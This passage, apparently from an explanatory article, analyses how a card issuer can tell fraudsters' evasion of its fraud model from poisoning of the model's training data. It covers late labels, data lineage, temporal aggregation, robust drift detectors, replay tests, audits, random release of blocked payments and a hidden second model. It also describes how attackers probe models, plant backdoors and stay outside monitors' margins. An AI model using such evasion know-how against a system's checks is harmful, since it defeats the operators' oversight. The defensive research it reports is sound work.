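| Only easily caught fraud declines | 750 | 500 | 200 | 350 | 475 |

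The last row describes a month in which the police arrest a gang whose frauds the model always caught. Its figures at day 30 are identical to those for the month with the late-reported disguise, although the issuer misses 500 frauds in the month of the arrests and 1,250 in the month of the disguise. The difference begins to show at day 60 and is obvious by day 120. If the victims never noticed the disguised frauds, the difference would never show in customers' reports.

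A change in reporting can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the issuer starts sending customers a phone notification for every purchase, and customers now report 60% of missed frauds within 30 days. A normal month then produces 300 reports. An analyst who still divides by the old rate of 0.4 will estimate 750 missed frauds when there are 500. The number of alerts would not have fallen, which is a reason to suspect an outdated reporting curve before disguised fraud.

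An issuer can measure its reporting curve only from months whose labels are nearly complete, so it always applies a curve several months old to new fraud. Separate curves for different kinds of payment would help, because a new disguise may well change the mix of payments, but they can't solve the problem for a kind of fraud that has never occurred.

### How far a delay postpones an alarm

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) measured the effect of late labels in a mental-health case. They trained a classifier on a survey of technology workers to predict from 22 answers whether a person had sought treatment. They also fitted a model of how the answers influence each other and used it to generate artificial respondents.

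Over 20 steps, researchers gradually halved the influence on treatment of one answer, whether the person's mental health interferes with work. The mix of answers stayed the same, so P(Y|X) changed while P(X) did not. The classifier's precision fell from 78% to 69%. One label-free monitor raised an alarm in 14 of the 21 samples, one of which was taken before the change. These were false alarms because the input distribution had not changed.

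A monitor with access to labels raised an alarm whenever precision was more than five points below its starting level. Each step lasted about 1.7 days at the assumed rate of 300 people a day. The first alarm came at step 6, around day 10, with immediate labels, and at step 10, around day 17, with labels a week late. The monitor raised no alarm when labels were a month or a year late.

The one-month result is less worrying than it sounds, because the simulation lasted only about 33 days. A one-month delay equals 18 steps, so the only labels that arrived before the end were from the beginning, when precision had barely changed. If Lafrance and colleagues had kept the monitor running, the same alarm would have come at step 24, around day 40.

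In this test, every label is late by the same amount, so the lag only delays each alarm. But fraud labels arrive unevenly, and the test tracked precision, whereas recall is the figure a fraud team has to wait for.

### What the training records preserve

To investigate poisoning, an operator needs data lineage, a record of the transactions, label values, code and settings that went into each model.

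The original label is lost if a late report overwrites it. If the issuer trains on payments once they are 30 days old, the headphones bought with a stolen card on 3 March enter the training set on 2 April as a legitimate purchase. The cardholder reports the purchase on 10 May, and the label changes to fraud. A database that stores every change will show that any model trained between 2 April and 10 May could have learned the wrong label, but one that stores only the current value will just show a correctly labelled fraud.

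With this history, an operator can count how many of a model's training labels later turned out to be wrong. The invented issuer normally has 300 wrong labels per month of data if it trains after 30 days. During the evasion attack with the usual reporting speed, it has 750, because 60% of the 1,250 missed frauds are still unreported when it trains. Evasion can therefore also cause a rise in corrections, and the rise doesn't show that the next model got worse. The evidence for poisoning is stronger if the corrected labels cluster among the kinds of payment that the new model scores lower than the old one did.

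The source of each label is useful as well. An investigator's finding, a chargeback, a customer's confirmation and an assumed-legitimate label can all end up as the same value in a training set. If the operator keeps the source, each route for poisoning leaves a different trace:

| Route | Later changes to the label | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud | Many, from legitimate to fraud | The end of the waiting period |
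| False reports | Few, unless someone investigates the accounts | Customers' reports, perhaps from linked accounts |
| Crafted examples | None, because the label is true | Same as for any genuine payment |
| Tampering | Some with no matching report or investigation | A staff or system account |

The date when recall starts to drop also helps tell the two attacks apart, provided the operator sorts missed frauds by transaction date. Suppose a new model goes live on 1 April and recall immediately drops from 75% to 55%, so that missed frauds rise from 500 to 900 a month. The rise starts on 1 April if missed frauds are sorted by transaction date and adjusted for reports still to come, but it is spread over the following four months if they are sorted by report date. A drop that coincides with a model release suggests a problem with the model, while one that begins between releases suggests a change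 in the payments.

This clue is weak for an operator that retrains every night, because every loss then begins just after a release. A backdoor can also weaken it, because the loss begins when the attacker first uses the pattern, perhaps months after the model learned it.

Slow poisoning leaves no clear starting date. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested a "Boiling Frog" attack on a detector of unusual network traffic. The attacker increased the amount of poison each week by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15%. The amount doubles in five weeks at 15% and in 70 weeks at 1%. The faster schedules made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while the slower ones took far longer but were harder to notice. An operator that compares each model only with the one before it could miss such an attack, so it should keep some much older versions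 for comparison.

### Poison that filters and accuracy figures miss

Outlier filters, which discard the most unusual records before training, did not consistently help in the Italian bank experiment, because the frauds resembled normal transfers. Discarding the most unusual 1% of a month's payments would also remove 10,000 of the invented issuer's records, many of them from customers who were travelling or had made a rare large purchase.

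Some filters compare labels instead, and flag a record if its label differs from those of similar records. In the earlier example, 500 disguised frauds looked like 10,000 genuine payments. About 95% of the payments around each disguised fraud are legitimate, so its false label matches most of theirs. Label changes also leave the features untouched, which is why Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, describe them as particularly hard to detect with ordinary input checks.

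Correctly labelled poison is even harder to detect, because only its features could reveal it. In the malware study, Yang and colleagues assumed that analysts could not examine each file closely enough to notice a small change.

Overall accuracy is a poor test for poisoning because fraud is rare. The invented issuer's model makes 2,000 errors per million transactions (1,500 false alarms and 500 missed frauds), so its accuracy is 99.8%. A model that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy, even though it would miss all 2,000 frauds.

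The same weakness appears in an experiment by Nwokoye and colleagues on attacks against internet-connected devices. They gave 40% of the training records a wrong label, and the accuracy of one simple classifier, a Hoeffding tree, stayed at 94.2%. The printed precision and recall match those of a classifier that gives every record the more common label, so the poisoning had little to damage, and the steady accuracy is little evidence of robustness.

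Accuracy is also a poor way to detect backdoors. As Yang and colleagues explain, a model with a backdoor should still perform well on ordinary inputs, so it will pass a test on known frauds if none of them has the attacker's pattern. Once the attacker uses the backdoor for 100 frauds a month that the model would otherwise have caught, recall falls from 75% to 70%, but accuracy only falls from 99.80% to 99.79%. Recall for each kind of fraud would be more informative than accuracy, but only after somebody has reported frauds with the pattern.

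### Defences based on the dates of records

Most guarantees against poisoning assume a limit on the number of poisoned records. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead limit the attack's earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began) and duration (the time from the first poisoned record to the last). Within those limits, the attacker may add or remove any number of records. The key assumption is that an attacker can't directly set a record's date.

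Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model for each period on data from that period or the last few periods. The latest models then vote on each new case. Suppose that, without an attack, 20 of 24 monthly models would class a payment as fraud. An attack that began seven months ago can have affected only the latest seven models. Even if the attacker reversed all seven votes, the payment would still count as fraud by 13 votes to 11.

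The same calculation can help an operator investigate suspected poisoning. If the vote is 20 to 4 for "legitimate", an attack must have begun at least eight months ago to have produced that result, so the operator knows how far back to look for clean data. However, the guarantee covers only the stability of the vote, and 20 models can agree on a wrong answer without any attacker.

Wang and Feizi tested the defence by having models sort 191,939 news headlines, published between 2012 and 2017, into 41 categories. Combining the votes of 24 models, each trained on one month of data, guaranteed protection for a sizeable share of the headlines. The guarantee covered attacks that had begun as much as eight to eleven months earlier, or had lasted as long as six to nine months. Training each model on several months of data weakened the protection against long attacks, because each poisoned month then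 affected several models. For example, if each model learns from three months of data, a six-month attack can affect up to eight models.

Applying this to fraud raises two difficulties. A fraudster can't backdate a payment, but a report made in July can change the label of a payment made in March, so false reports and tampering can put new poison into old months. To account for this, the operator would have to date each record by the last change to its label, but that would make many genuine frauds look newer than they are.

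Missed fraud also enters the training data every month. If one group has used the same disguise for two years, all 24 models may have learned from it, and the guarantee then gives no protection. Relying on old models also reduces accuracy when behaviour changes quickly. In the headline data, accuracy for world news was 59% after training on the latest month but 26% after training on the latest twelve, while accuracy for travel rose from 52% to 62%. Fraud may be more like world news.

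In later work, *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who sees the model after every update and chooses the next poisoned record accordingly. They point out that the attacker in the headline study poisons the data in one go, without watching how the model responds. Assuming each new record has a fixed chance of being poisoned, they calculate an upper limit on the average damage over the long run. So far they can do this for estimating an average and for simple linear classifiers, but not for the tree-based models and neural networks common in fraud detection.

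### Separating real drift from poisoned drift

In 2020, Korycki and Krawczyk designed a drift detector meant to recognise poison by itself, so that the model adapts only to genuine changes. They distinguish two kinds of poisoned drift. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker corrupts individual records, for example by changing their labels. In concept-based poisoning, the attacker adds a group of records that form a coherent false pattern, which outlier filters will miss. *Learn to Adapt* (2022), a paper on drift detection in security, uses the same division.

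Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct recent records. If it starts reconstructing new records poorly, the data have probably changed. Two additions are meant to resist poisoning. One limits how much extreme records can influence the network's training, and the other switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared it with five standard detectors on twelve data streams, six artificial and six real. The real streams included data on network intrusions, particle physics and protein structures, but no payments. For instance-based poisoning, they gave 5% to 25% of the records a random wrong label. For concept-based poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 records each. Every detector worked with the same type of classifier, so differences in classifier accuracy should reflect how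 well each detector timed the updates.

The new detector ranked first on all twelve streams under both attacks. Under instance-based poisoning, its robustness scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95, while the others scored 0.40 to 0.87. Under concept-based poisoning, it scored 0.60 to 0.90 and the others 0.17 to 0.74. With the standard detectors, the classifier eventually did worse than random guessing under this attack. The new detector still ranked first when only 5% to 30% of records had labels, scoring 0.48 to 0.81 under concept-based poisoning, compared with 0.07 to 0.60 for the others. Removing either addition made it less robust.

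The paper defines these scores as the share of accuracy lost to poisoning, which would make low scores better, but it treats high scores as better throughout. They may be the share of accuracy retained. The accuracy graphs support the new detector's lead, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

The experiment also only partly answers the main question, because it measures whether the classifier stayed accurate, not how often the detector correctly identified a drift as malicious. Labels were either immediate or missing, never late, and the attacks used far more poison than the 0.011% to 0.043% in the Italian bank experiment.

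The reasoning behind the detector also raises a concern for fraud. Korycki and Krawczyk expect a real change to become increasingly common in the data, while an attack is usually a small part of it and may come and go. But a new kind of genuine fraud also looks like this, since it may account for one payment in several thousand and stop when the gang moves on. A detector that resists small, irregular changes could therefore stop the model from learning the new frauds it needs to catch.

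Later tests of ordinary detectors give little reason to treat their alarms as a sign of poisoning. Nwokoye and colleagues counted the alarms of a detector that watches the gaps between a classifier's errors. With the Hoeffding tree, it raised 13 alarms on clean labels, 13 when 40% of records had wrong labels, and 10 when all of them did. With another classifier, the counts were 0, 15 and 10. The study was small and did not test the robust detector. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that common detection methods can also miss real drift if it follows certain patterns.

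### Replaying the old and the new model

An operator that has kept its old models can separate a change in the model from a change in the payments more directly. It runs both the old and new models on two sets of frauds with trusted labels, one from before the loss began and one from after. The Italian bank experiment did not include this comparison, so its results could not separate evasion from poisoning.

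*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) offers some support for inferring causes from patterns of change. In its simulations, drifts with different causes changed the data and a model's predictions in distinct ways. Those causes were all in the process that generated the data, whereas in the replay test the cause may also be a change in the model.

The next table gives invented recall figures for four possible results.

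| Result | Old model, earlier frauds | Old model, later frauds | New model, earlier frauds | New model, later frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss follows the model | 75% | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| Loss follows the data | 75% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| Loss needs both | 75% | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Mixed | 75% | 65% | 67% | 50% |

If the new model's recall is 55% on both sets while the old model still reaches 75%, something went wrong in retraining, either poisoning or an ordinary fault such as a miscalculated feature. If the old model also drops to 55%, but only on the later frauds, the frauds have changed, which points to evasion or ordinary drift.

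A backdoor would probably produce the result in the third row. The new model detects the earlier frauds well because none of them contains the attacker's pattern, so an operator that tested it only on those frauds would find nothing wrong. The old model detects the later frauds well because it never learned the pattern. An accidental weakness in the new model could produce the same result if it happened to affect recent frauds.

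In the mixed case, recall has fallen by 25 points, from 75% to 50%. The old model loses 10 points on the later frauds, so those 10 points come from changes in the payments. The new model is 8 points worse than the old one on the earlier frauds, so those 8 points come from the model. The remaining 7 points appear only when the new model scores the later frauds. At 2,000 frauds a month, these parts amount to 200, 160 and 140 extra missed frauds.

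We would expect this kind of result when disguised frauds get past the old model and then poison the new one. The operator would have both problems, so a single diagnosis would be incomplete.

#### Making the comparison fair

The operator should choose each model's threshold so that both models flag the same number of transactions, such as 3,000 of the same million. Two models can rank payments equally well but use different score scales, so the same threshold might give 3,000 alerts from one and 2,000 from the other. The smaller number would look like a loss of recall.

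The models should also receive the features as the system calculated them at the time. The effect of an unnoticed fraud on the victim's spending history then correctly counts as a change in the data, because it occurs even if nobody retrains the model.

Late labels can completely hide the loss in recall. Suppose the new model catches 1,100 of 2,000 frauds and misses 900, a true recall of 55%. After 30 days, customers have reported 360 of the missed frauds, so recorded recall is 1,100 out of 1,460, or 75%. If the operator compares this with the fully reported figure for an earlier month, also 75%, it will see no loss. It has to compare both months after the same 30 days of reporting, which gives 75% now against 88% then, or use the reporting curve to estimate how many missed frauds will eventually be reported.

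The trusted set also needs to contain frauds that were found without using either model's score, such as those from an audit sample. If the frauds are there because the new model flagged them, the new model catches all of them by definition, and the old model looks worse than it is.

With 400 such frauds from each period, chance would typically move each recall figure by about two points. A 20-point drop is clearly larger than that, but the 7-point remainder in the mixed case depends on four uncertain figures and could be noise. Slow poisoning is hard to detect for the same reason. If retraining every two weeks lowered recall by one point each time, comparing consecutive versions would not reveal it, but the loss after six months would be 13 points. Replaying a version from six months ago would expose the loss, unless that version was already poisoned.

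#### From cause to intent

When the loss follows the model, the operator can use data lineage to run two more tests. The first is to run the current training code on the old model's data. If recall returns to 75%, the code works and the newer data are the likely cause. If it stays at 55%, the fault is probably in the code or settings. The second test is to correct the labels that later reports have shown to be false and retrain on otherwise identical data. If this restores recall, the false labels caused the loss. If it doesn't, the cause could still be correctly labelled poison, unnoticed tampering or unreported fraud.

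Even a clear result doesn't show that anyone meant to damage the model, since fraudsters can poison it unintentionally. Similarly, a gang may change what it buys to disguise itself after studying the classifier, or because the new goods are easier to resell.

Evidence of intent has to come from other records. A series of small payments just below the model's threshold, shortly before larger frauds of the same kind, would suggest probing. Genuine purchases from several linked accounts, all with the same odd combination of features as a later fraud, would suggest a planned backdoor.

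## Can an operator create evidence that the attacks would not leave?

Customers' reports reveal only the fraud that customers notice, and replaying an old model is useful only if the operator has fraud cases whose labels it can trust. To learn more, the operator can investigate payments that nobody suspects, let through a few that it would normally block, or run a second model whose outputs fraudsters never see.

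### Auditing approved payments

In a normal month the invented issuer approves 997,000 payments, 500 of them fraudulent, so its missed-fraud rate is about 0.05%. When fraudsters disguise half of the frauds it used to catch, it misses 1,250 and the rate rises to about 0.125%. The issuer can detect this by investigating a random sample of approved payments. If it accepts a false alarm in 5% of normal months and wants to detect the disguise 80% of the time, the number of audits it needs is roughly

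n = [(1.645 × √p₀ + 0.842 × √p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two rates. This gives about 7,900. The sample would contain about four frauds in a normal month and ten under the disguise, and the issuer would raise the alarm at eight. With counts this small, the formula is slightly optimistic. An exact calculation puts the chance of detection at 77%, and reaching 80% would take about 9,100 audits.

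The 7,900 audits would cover less than 1% of approved payments, but they would occupy investigators who handle 3,000 cases a month for more than two and a half months. In normal times, investigators would find one fraud in every 2,000 audits, compared with one in every two alerts they investigate. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) proves that random inspection finds fraud only in proportion to the number of transactions inspected. Auditing 0.8% of approved payments therefore stops about 0.8% of the missed fraud, so audits are worth the investigators' time only as a measurement.

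An audit is most useful for frauds that victims report late or never, because it doesn't depend on them noticing. For an ordinary disguise, the operator can get the same answer from customers' early reports within weeks and at almost no cost.

The issuer needs fewer audits if alerts have already dropped, because it only has to find out whether fraud has halved, which would leave a missed-fraud rate of 0.025%, or whether fraudsters have disguised it. By the same formula, about 3,100 audits would distinguish the two. Auditing only a risky segment reduces the number further. Suppose half of the missed frauds, both before and after the disguise, are among 20,000 approved payments to first-time recipients. The missed-fraud rate in that segment then rises from 1.25% to about 3.1%, and roughly 310 audits would detect the change. The issuer may already have the staff for this, because the disguise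 has cut its alerts by 750 a month.

A fraudster can't avoid a random audit by changing a payment's features, since the selection doesn't depend on them. But a fraudster who discovers that the issuer audits only payments to first-time recipients can switch to other kinds of payments, so the issuer should still select some audits at random from all approved payments.

### Can an audit establish the truth?

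The calculation assumes that every investigation reaches the right answer. Tax and colleagues warn that investigators can overlook well-hidden fraud. A cardholder may not answer the phone, remember a small purchase, or recognise the merchant's trading name. A thief who has taken over the customer's phone number may confirm the payment, so investigators should use contact details that predate any recent change.

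Errors in either direction mean the issuer must audit many more payments. If investigators recognise only 60% of the frauds they examine, the issuer needs about 13,100 audits instead of 7,900 to detect the same disguise. If they instead wrongly label one genuine payment in 1,000 as fraud, it needs about 19,100, because a sample of 7,900 in a normal month would contain about eight mislabelled genuine payments and only four real frauds.

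The issuer can measure part of this error by mixing old frauds into the audit, with their labels removed, and counting how many the investigators recognise. It can also check how many of the audited payments they cleared were later disputed. Neither check covers a kind of fraud that investigators can't recognise and victims never notice.

How often to audit is also uncertain. Solozobov provisionally suggests checking ground truth more often than every 30 days, because the evidence-sufficiency score in the simulation falls below 0.5 after about a month. But the simulation used the deliberately weak model, which scored about 0.66 even with fresh and complete labels. If reliability were 0.7, which is above the minimum the score requires, instead of 0.133, the starting score would be 0.91. The 30-day limit therefore depends on the model as well as on the age of the labels.

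### Weighting the sample by risk

An operator can choose which payments to investigate at random, with riskier payments more likely to be chosen. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) proposes this for insurers, who typically investigate only the claims with the highest predicted risk. A model trained on those investigations gets few examples of the claims it scores as low-risk, so the insurer may never discover that the model underestimates their risk.

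Under Revelas and colleagues' alternative, a claim with twice the predicted risk is twice as likely to be investigated, and every claim has some chance of selection. In simulations, this strategy appeared to learn the true relationship between a claim's features and fraud, while the usual strategy could fail to. They also prove that, in their setting, the insurer can update its model as if it had chosen claims at random, provided each choice depends only on what it has already observed. They conjecture, but have not proved, the conditions for learning the true relationship in the long run. The simulations also assume a fixed relationship between features and fraud, which an adaptive fraudster would change.

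To estimate a fraud rate from a weighted sample, the operator has to correct for the unequal chances of selection. A fraud that had a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 frauds, and one that had a 10% chance counts as 10.

Weighting audits by risk score works badly against well-disguised fraud, because it gets a low score. The issuer's approved payments have an average score of about 0.0005. If the 750 disguised frauds each score 0.0001 and the issuer spreads 7,900 audits in proportion to the scores, it would expect to select about one of those frauds, compared with six in a purely random sample. An operator that needs both to find risks the model has missed completely and to learn about those it partly detects can divide its audits between random sampling, which is better for the first, and weighted sampling, which is better for the second.

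### Letting some blocked payments through

To learn about the payments that a system blocks automatically, an operator has to let some of them through, because audits of approved payments do not cover them. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat explains how the payment processor Stripe does this.

In Manapat's simplest version, the system blocks payments that score above 50 but releases a random 5% of them. In an example with invented figures, 900,000 payments score below the threshold and 100,000 score above it, so Stripe releases 5,000. If 4,000 of those turn out to be fraud, about 80,000 of the payments above the threshold are fraudulent, because each released payment represents 20. Customers report another 10,000 frauds among the payments below the threshold. Recall is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%, and precision is 80,000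 out of 100,000, or 80%.

The operator also includes the released payments in the next model's training data, giving each a weight of 20. Without them, the data would contain only the frauds that the old model missed. Manapat points out in an earlier abstract that this biases the next model towards the fraud that is left. In the talk's example, an operator retrains after a year with the same features and algorithm, and the new model is much worse. Manapat attributes most of this decline in performance to the operator's own blocking, although people often blame fraudsters for adapting. An operator could easily mistake such a decline for poisoning, because it begins with a new model.

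Releasing payments at the same rate regardless of score wastes money on obvious fraud. Manapat's improved version releases more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. The operator records each payment's chance of release and weights the result accordingly. It can then use the same data to test many other models and thresholds.

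However, rarely released payments can make the estimates unstable, because a payment released with a chance of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. When Stripe first calculated precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the window.

Another complication is that fraudsters often retry declined cards. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of release, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance that at least one got through. Manapat recommends deciding once per payment session, because the statistics require independent events. This also removes the advantage of retrying within a session. A fraudster could still start new sessions, so it would be safer to make one decision per card and keep it for some time.

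Random release is of limited use against evasion, since disguised frauds are already among the approved payments. It is more useful against attacks that cause false alarms. If organised false disputes have led a model to block ordinary customers, many of the released payments will turn out to be genuine. But the operator still has to wait for customers to report the fraudulent ones, and Manapat's example allows 60 days for disputes to arrive.

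#### Who pays for the experiment?

If the invented issuer automatically blocked all but 5% of its 3,000 monthly alerts, it would let through 150 payments, 75 of them fraudulent. That sample would be enough to estimate precision to within about four percentage points. If each fraud cost as much as the 180-dollar headphones, the issuer would lose 13,500 dollars a month, more than the 10,000 dollars a month that Manapat imagines a risk team allowing for deliberate fraud losses.

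The ethical difficulty is that the operator knowingly lets crimes go ahead, and other people may bear the cost. In the fraud that Manapat describes, the cardholder gets the money back, the merchant bears the loss, and the payment processor gets the data. The processor could compensate the merchant, but the cardholder would still have to dispute the payment, and the thief would still profit.

An operator could exclude large payments or vulnerable customers, but it would then learn nothing about how the model treats them. Tax and colleagues mention choosing payments with a low expected cost or high model uncertainty. This makes each release cheaper or more informative, but it doesn't settle who should bear the loss.

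### A hidden second model

An operator can use a second model without deliberately accepting fraud losses, although it needs some labels. The idea grew out of margin density monitoring, which *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) proposed as a way to avoid constant labelling. A classifier's margin is the region near its decision boundary, where it is least certain. For an ensemble of models, the margin can be the region where its members disagree. The monitor tracks the share of inputs that fall in the margin, and a sharp change in that share triggers a request for labels.

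This ignores many harmless changes that a monitor of individual features would report. But it still uses only inputs, so the limit on all label-free monitors applies to it too. A careful attacker can also stay out of the margin. In their 2018 paper, Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attackers who trained their own ensemble on the results of their probes and discarded any planned attack on which the ensemble's members disagreed too much. In streams with a single attack of this kind, margin density missed it on all four data sets.

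A design called Predict-Detect divides the features between two models. The prediction model makes every decision, so an attacker can learn about it by probing. The detection model uses the remaining features and never influences a decision.

Suppose every legitimate record has the value 1 for both of two features, and every malicious record has 0 for both. If the deployed prediction model uses both features, an attacker who probes it will learn to submit (1, 1), which looks exactly like a legitimate record. If it uses only the first feature, (1, 0) and (1, 1) both pass, and probing cannot reveal that the second feature matters. An attacker who then submits (1, 0) gets past the prediction model, but a separate detection model that uses the second feature classifies the record as malicious.

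The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the features by how well they separate the classes, and deal them out alternately so that both models receive useful ones.
2. Measure how often the models disagree on ordinary data, and how much that rate varies.
3. Track a running average of disagreement on new data. The rule is Dₜ = λDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)dₜ, where dₜ is 1 if the models disagree on the latest record and 0 if they agree, and λ is slightly below 1.
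4. If the average moves too far from normal, label a batch of new records. Retrain if they confirm that accuracy has fallen.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on artificial data, mouse movements from people and bots, phishing websites, and handwritten digits. The table shows the results for streams with five successive attacks. The version of Predict-Detect shown divided the features again after each attack.

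| Data | Accuracy without updates | Accuracy with margin density (attacks detected) | Accuracy with Predict-Detect (attacks detected) | Accuracy with all labels available at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 55% | 55% (0) | 91% (5) | 95% |
| Mouse movements | 55% | 55% (0) | 97% (5) | 98% |
| Phishing | 51% | 62% (2) | 95% (5) | 96% |
| Digits | 53% | 73% (2) | 94% (5) | 95% |

This version needed labels for 5% of the records. Another version, which kept the original division of features, needed 5% to 7% because it raised one or two false alarms on three of the data sets. The average across both versions was under 6%. Keeping the division fixed protects the secret better, because dividing the features again exposes some that were hidden in the detection model.

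The visible model may become less accurate because it has fewer features. When Sethi and Kantardzic divided the phishing features between two models, the weaker model was 92% accurate, compared with 96% for a single model that used them all. For mouse movements and spam, accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

#### Applying it to payments

In those streams, half of the records were malicious, so an attack changed the disagreement rate greatly. At the invented issuer, the change would be much smaller. Suppose the two models normally disagree on 1% of a million payments, and all 750 disguised frauds add to the disagreements. The count would rise from 10,000 to 10,750. Random variation would typically change the count by only about 100, but a holiday or a new shopping habit could easily change it as much as the attack.

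The disagreements would still be a good place to look for fraud. About one in 14 would be a disguised fraud, compared with one missed fraud in every 800 approved payments. Sethi and Kantardzic found a similar benefit on artificial data in which 5% of the records were malicious. They could label only 25 records after an alarm. When they took half of these from the disagreements where possible, 48% of the labelled records were malicious, compared with 4% when they selected records at random.

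The detection model stays hidden only if the operator's actions don't reveal it. If the issuer immediately blocks every payment on which the models disagree, fraudsters can probe the detection model too. An attacker with a leaked data set can learn about both sets of features without probing, as in the 2020 bank experiment. Sethi and Kantardzic also leave open what happens if an attacker poisons the retraining or influences the labels that follow an alarm.

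### Can a model be too hard to evade?

Sethi and Kantardzic argue that making a model as hard as possible to evade can make attacks harder to detect. If the model relies on every informative feature, a patient attacker learns to match them all. The malicious records then overlap with legitimate ones, and no retraining on the same features can separate them. They call this "data nullification", a term from Kantchelian and colleagues (2013). The operator has to find new features before it can recover, so Sethi and Kantardzic would accept slightly easier evasion if it kept attacks detectable.

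Their experiments don't show data nullification. The comparison model in the table's last column used all the features and kept an accuracy of 95% to 98% when labels were available immediately, so the attacks must have remained distinguishable from legitimate records, even though the attackers had studied a model with no hidden features. The experiments support hiding a model as a way to detect attacks sooner, but not the stronger claim that using all the features makes recovery impossible.

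The argument also assumes that attackers can set every feature they learn about, which they often can't do in payments. Attackers might be unable to copy a customer's device or spending history even if they knew these features mattered, and leaving them out of the visible model would make fraud easier. Features that attackers can choose, such as the amount and the time, are better candidates for the detection model, if the visible model works well enough without them.

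Solozobov objects that careful attackers shape their inputs to fit the classifier's existing margin, so neither margin density nor disagreement between classifiers will reveal them. The objection is largely sound for margin density, which missed most of the attacks in the 2018 experiments. Predict-Detect was designed for this kind of attacker, and the objection applies to it only if the attacker also matches the hidden features. Such an attacker would defeat any monitor that relies only on those features, and the operator would need an audit or a customer's report to discover the fraud.

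### Building a trusted set

Audits and released payments can also supply a trusted set, meaning checked examples that an operator keeps out of automatic retraining. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) notes that many poisoning defences rely on having such a set, although it is hard to obtain.

The number of clean examples required varies widely. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, list defences for image classifiers that assume 100 or 1,000, and one that assumes a fifth of the training data. The purity of the clean set can matter more than its size. They report that five representative defences failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. One did worse than random guessing with a single poisoned image among 100. Careful inspection may not prevent this, because in a test, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered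 features but correct labels.

These figures come from images, but they are a reason for caution about treating approved payments as clean. A random sample of 10,000 of the issuer's approved payments would contain about five missed frauds, or 0.05%. Among payments to first-time recipients, the share would be 1.25%. The operator should therefore investigate the legitimate examples and wait for the reporting period to end.

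Finding enough frauds is harder. The replay test used 400 frauds from each period. If audits find one missed fraud in every 2,000 audits, finding 400 would take 800,000 audits. Most of the frauds will therefore have to come from investigators' alerts and customers' reports, with audits as a check on both. The operator also has to keep caught and missed frauds in their true proportions for the replay test to be fair.

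Audits alone give only a rough correction to the estimate of recall. If 7,900 audits find four frauds, and each represents about 126 missed frauds, the estimated total is roughly 500 missed frauds. But the audits could easily have found two or six by chance. With 1,500 caught frauds, estimated recall would then be 86% or 66% instead of 75%.

The operator's choice of legitimate examples also affects how easily an attacker can get into the set. If the operator prefers customers with long, spotless histories, a patient attacker can build such histories. Random selection limits the attacker to a proportionate share, so someone who makes 100 crafted purchases among a million payments can expect to place about one in a sample of 10,000. After selection, few people should be able to change the records, and a log should record every change. It also helps to reserve part of the set for rare use, since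 repeatedly choosing the model that scores best on the same examples favours models that happen to do well on those examples.

An operator that confirms an attack should also keep the poisoned records, clearly marked. Han and colleagues' method compares each training example with verified clean and poisoned examples, giving the most weight to the verified examples most similar to it. In one set of image experiments, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned examples in every test while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Records of linked purchases used to prepare a backdoor in a fraud model might help investigators find others in the same way, although nobody has shown that the method works on payments.

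Even a perfectly labelled set goes out of date. A set completed in March contains no examples of a disguise that fraudsters invent in April, so a new model could reach its usual 75% recall on the set and still miss every fraud that uses it. The operator can add a dated group of examples each month and leave the older groups unchanged. The older groups show whether a new model still catches earlier fraud, and the recent ones show whether it catches current fraud. But the issuer's customers take about 120 days to report nearly all the fraud they notice, so the newest complete group is always about four months old. For anything more recent, the issuer has only its investigators' findings, the early reports and the few frauds that its audits find.

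## When should a model under attack be retrained?

A fraud model that starts missing more fraud should be retrained on the latest data if fraudsters have found a new way to evade it, because only recent data contain examples of the new method. Retraining on those data can be wrong if someone has poisoned the training data, because the recent records may be causing the missed fraud. The operator should then hold those records back or return to an earlier model.

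The invented results of the replay test, which runs an old and a new model on the same frauds, illustrate the effects of a wrong choice. In one result, both models caught only 55% of the later frauds because the frauds had changed. Returning to the old model would gain nothing, and the issuer would still have to train a new one. In another, the new model caught 55% and the old one 75%. Returning to the old model would stop 400 more frauds a month at once, whereas retraining on the newest data would probably keep the poison and might add more. In the mixed result, the old model caught 65% and the new one 50%. Returning to the old model would stop 300 more frauds a month, but the issuer would still miss 200 more than normal until it had a model that could detect the disguised frauds.

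Missed frauds enter the training data as legitimate payments whether or not anyone intends it. An operator therefore has to decide how recent its training data should be, even if it agrees with Lunghi and colleagues that poisoning is extremely hard and is inclined to retrain as fast as possible.

### The price of waiting

Under the evasion attack, the invented issuer misses 1,250 frauds a month instead of 500. Suppose it labels every unreported fraud as legitimate when it trains on a month of payments. If it waits until the payments are 30 days old, customers have reported 40% of the missed frauds, and the other 750 are mislabeled in the training data. At 60 days, 375 are mislabeled, and at 120 days, about 63.

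The disguise lets through 750 more frauds a month than normal, so if the issuer waits from day 30 to day 120, about 2,250 extra frauds get through. If each costs 180 dollars, like the headphones, the loss is about 405,000 dollars.

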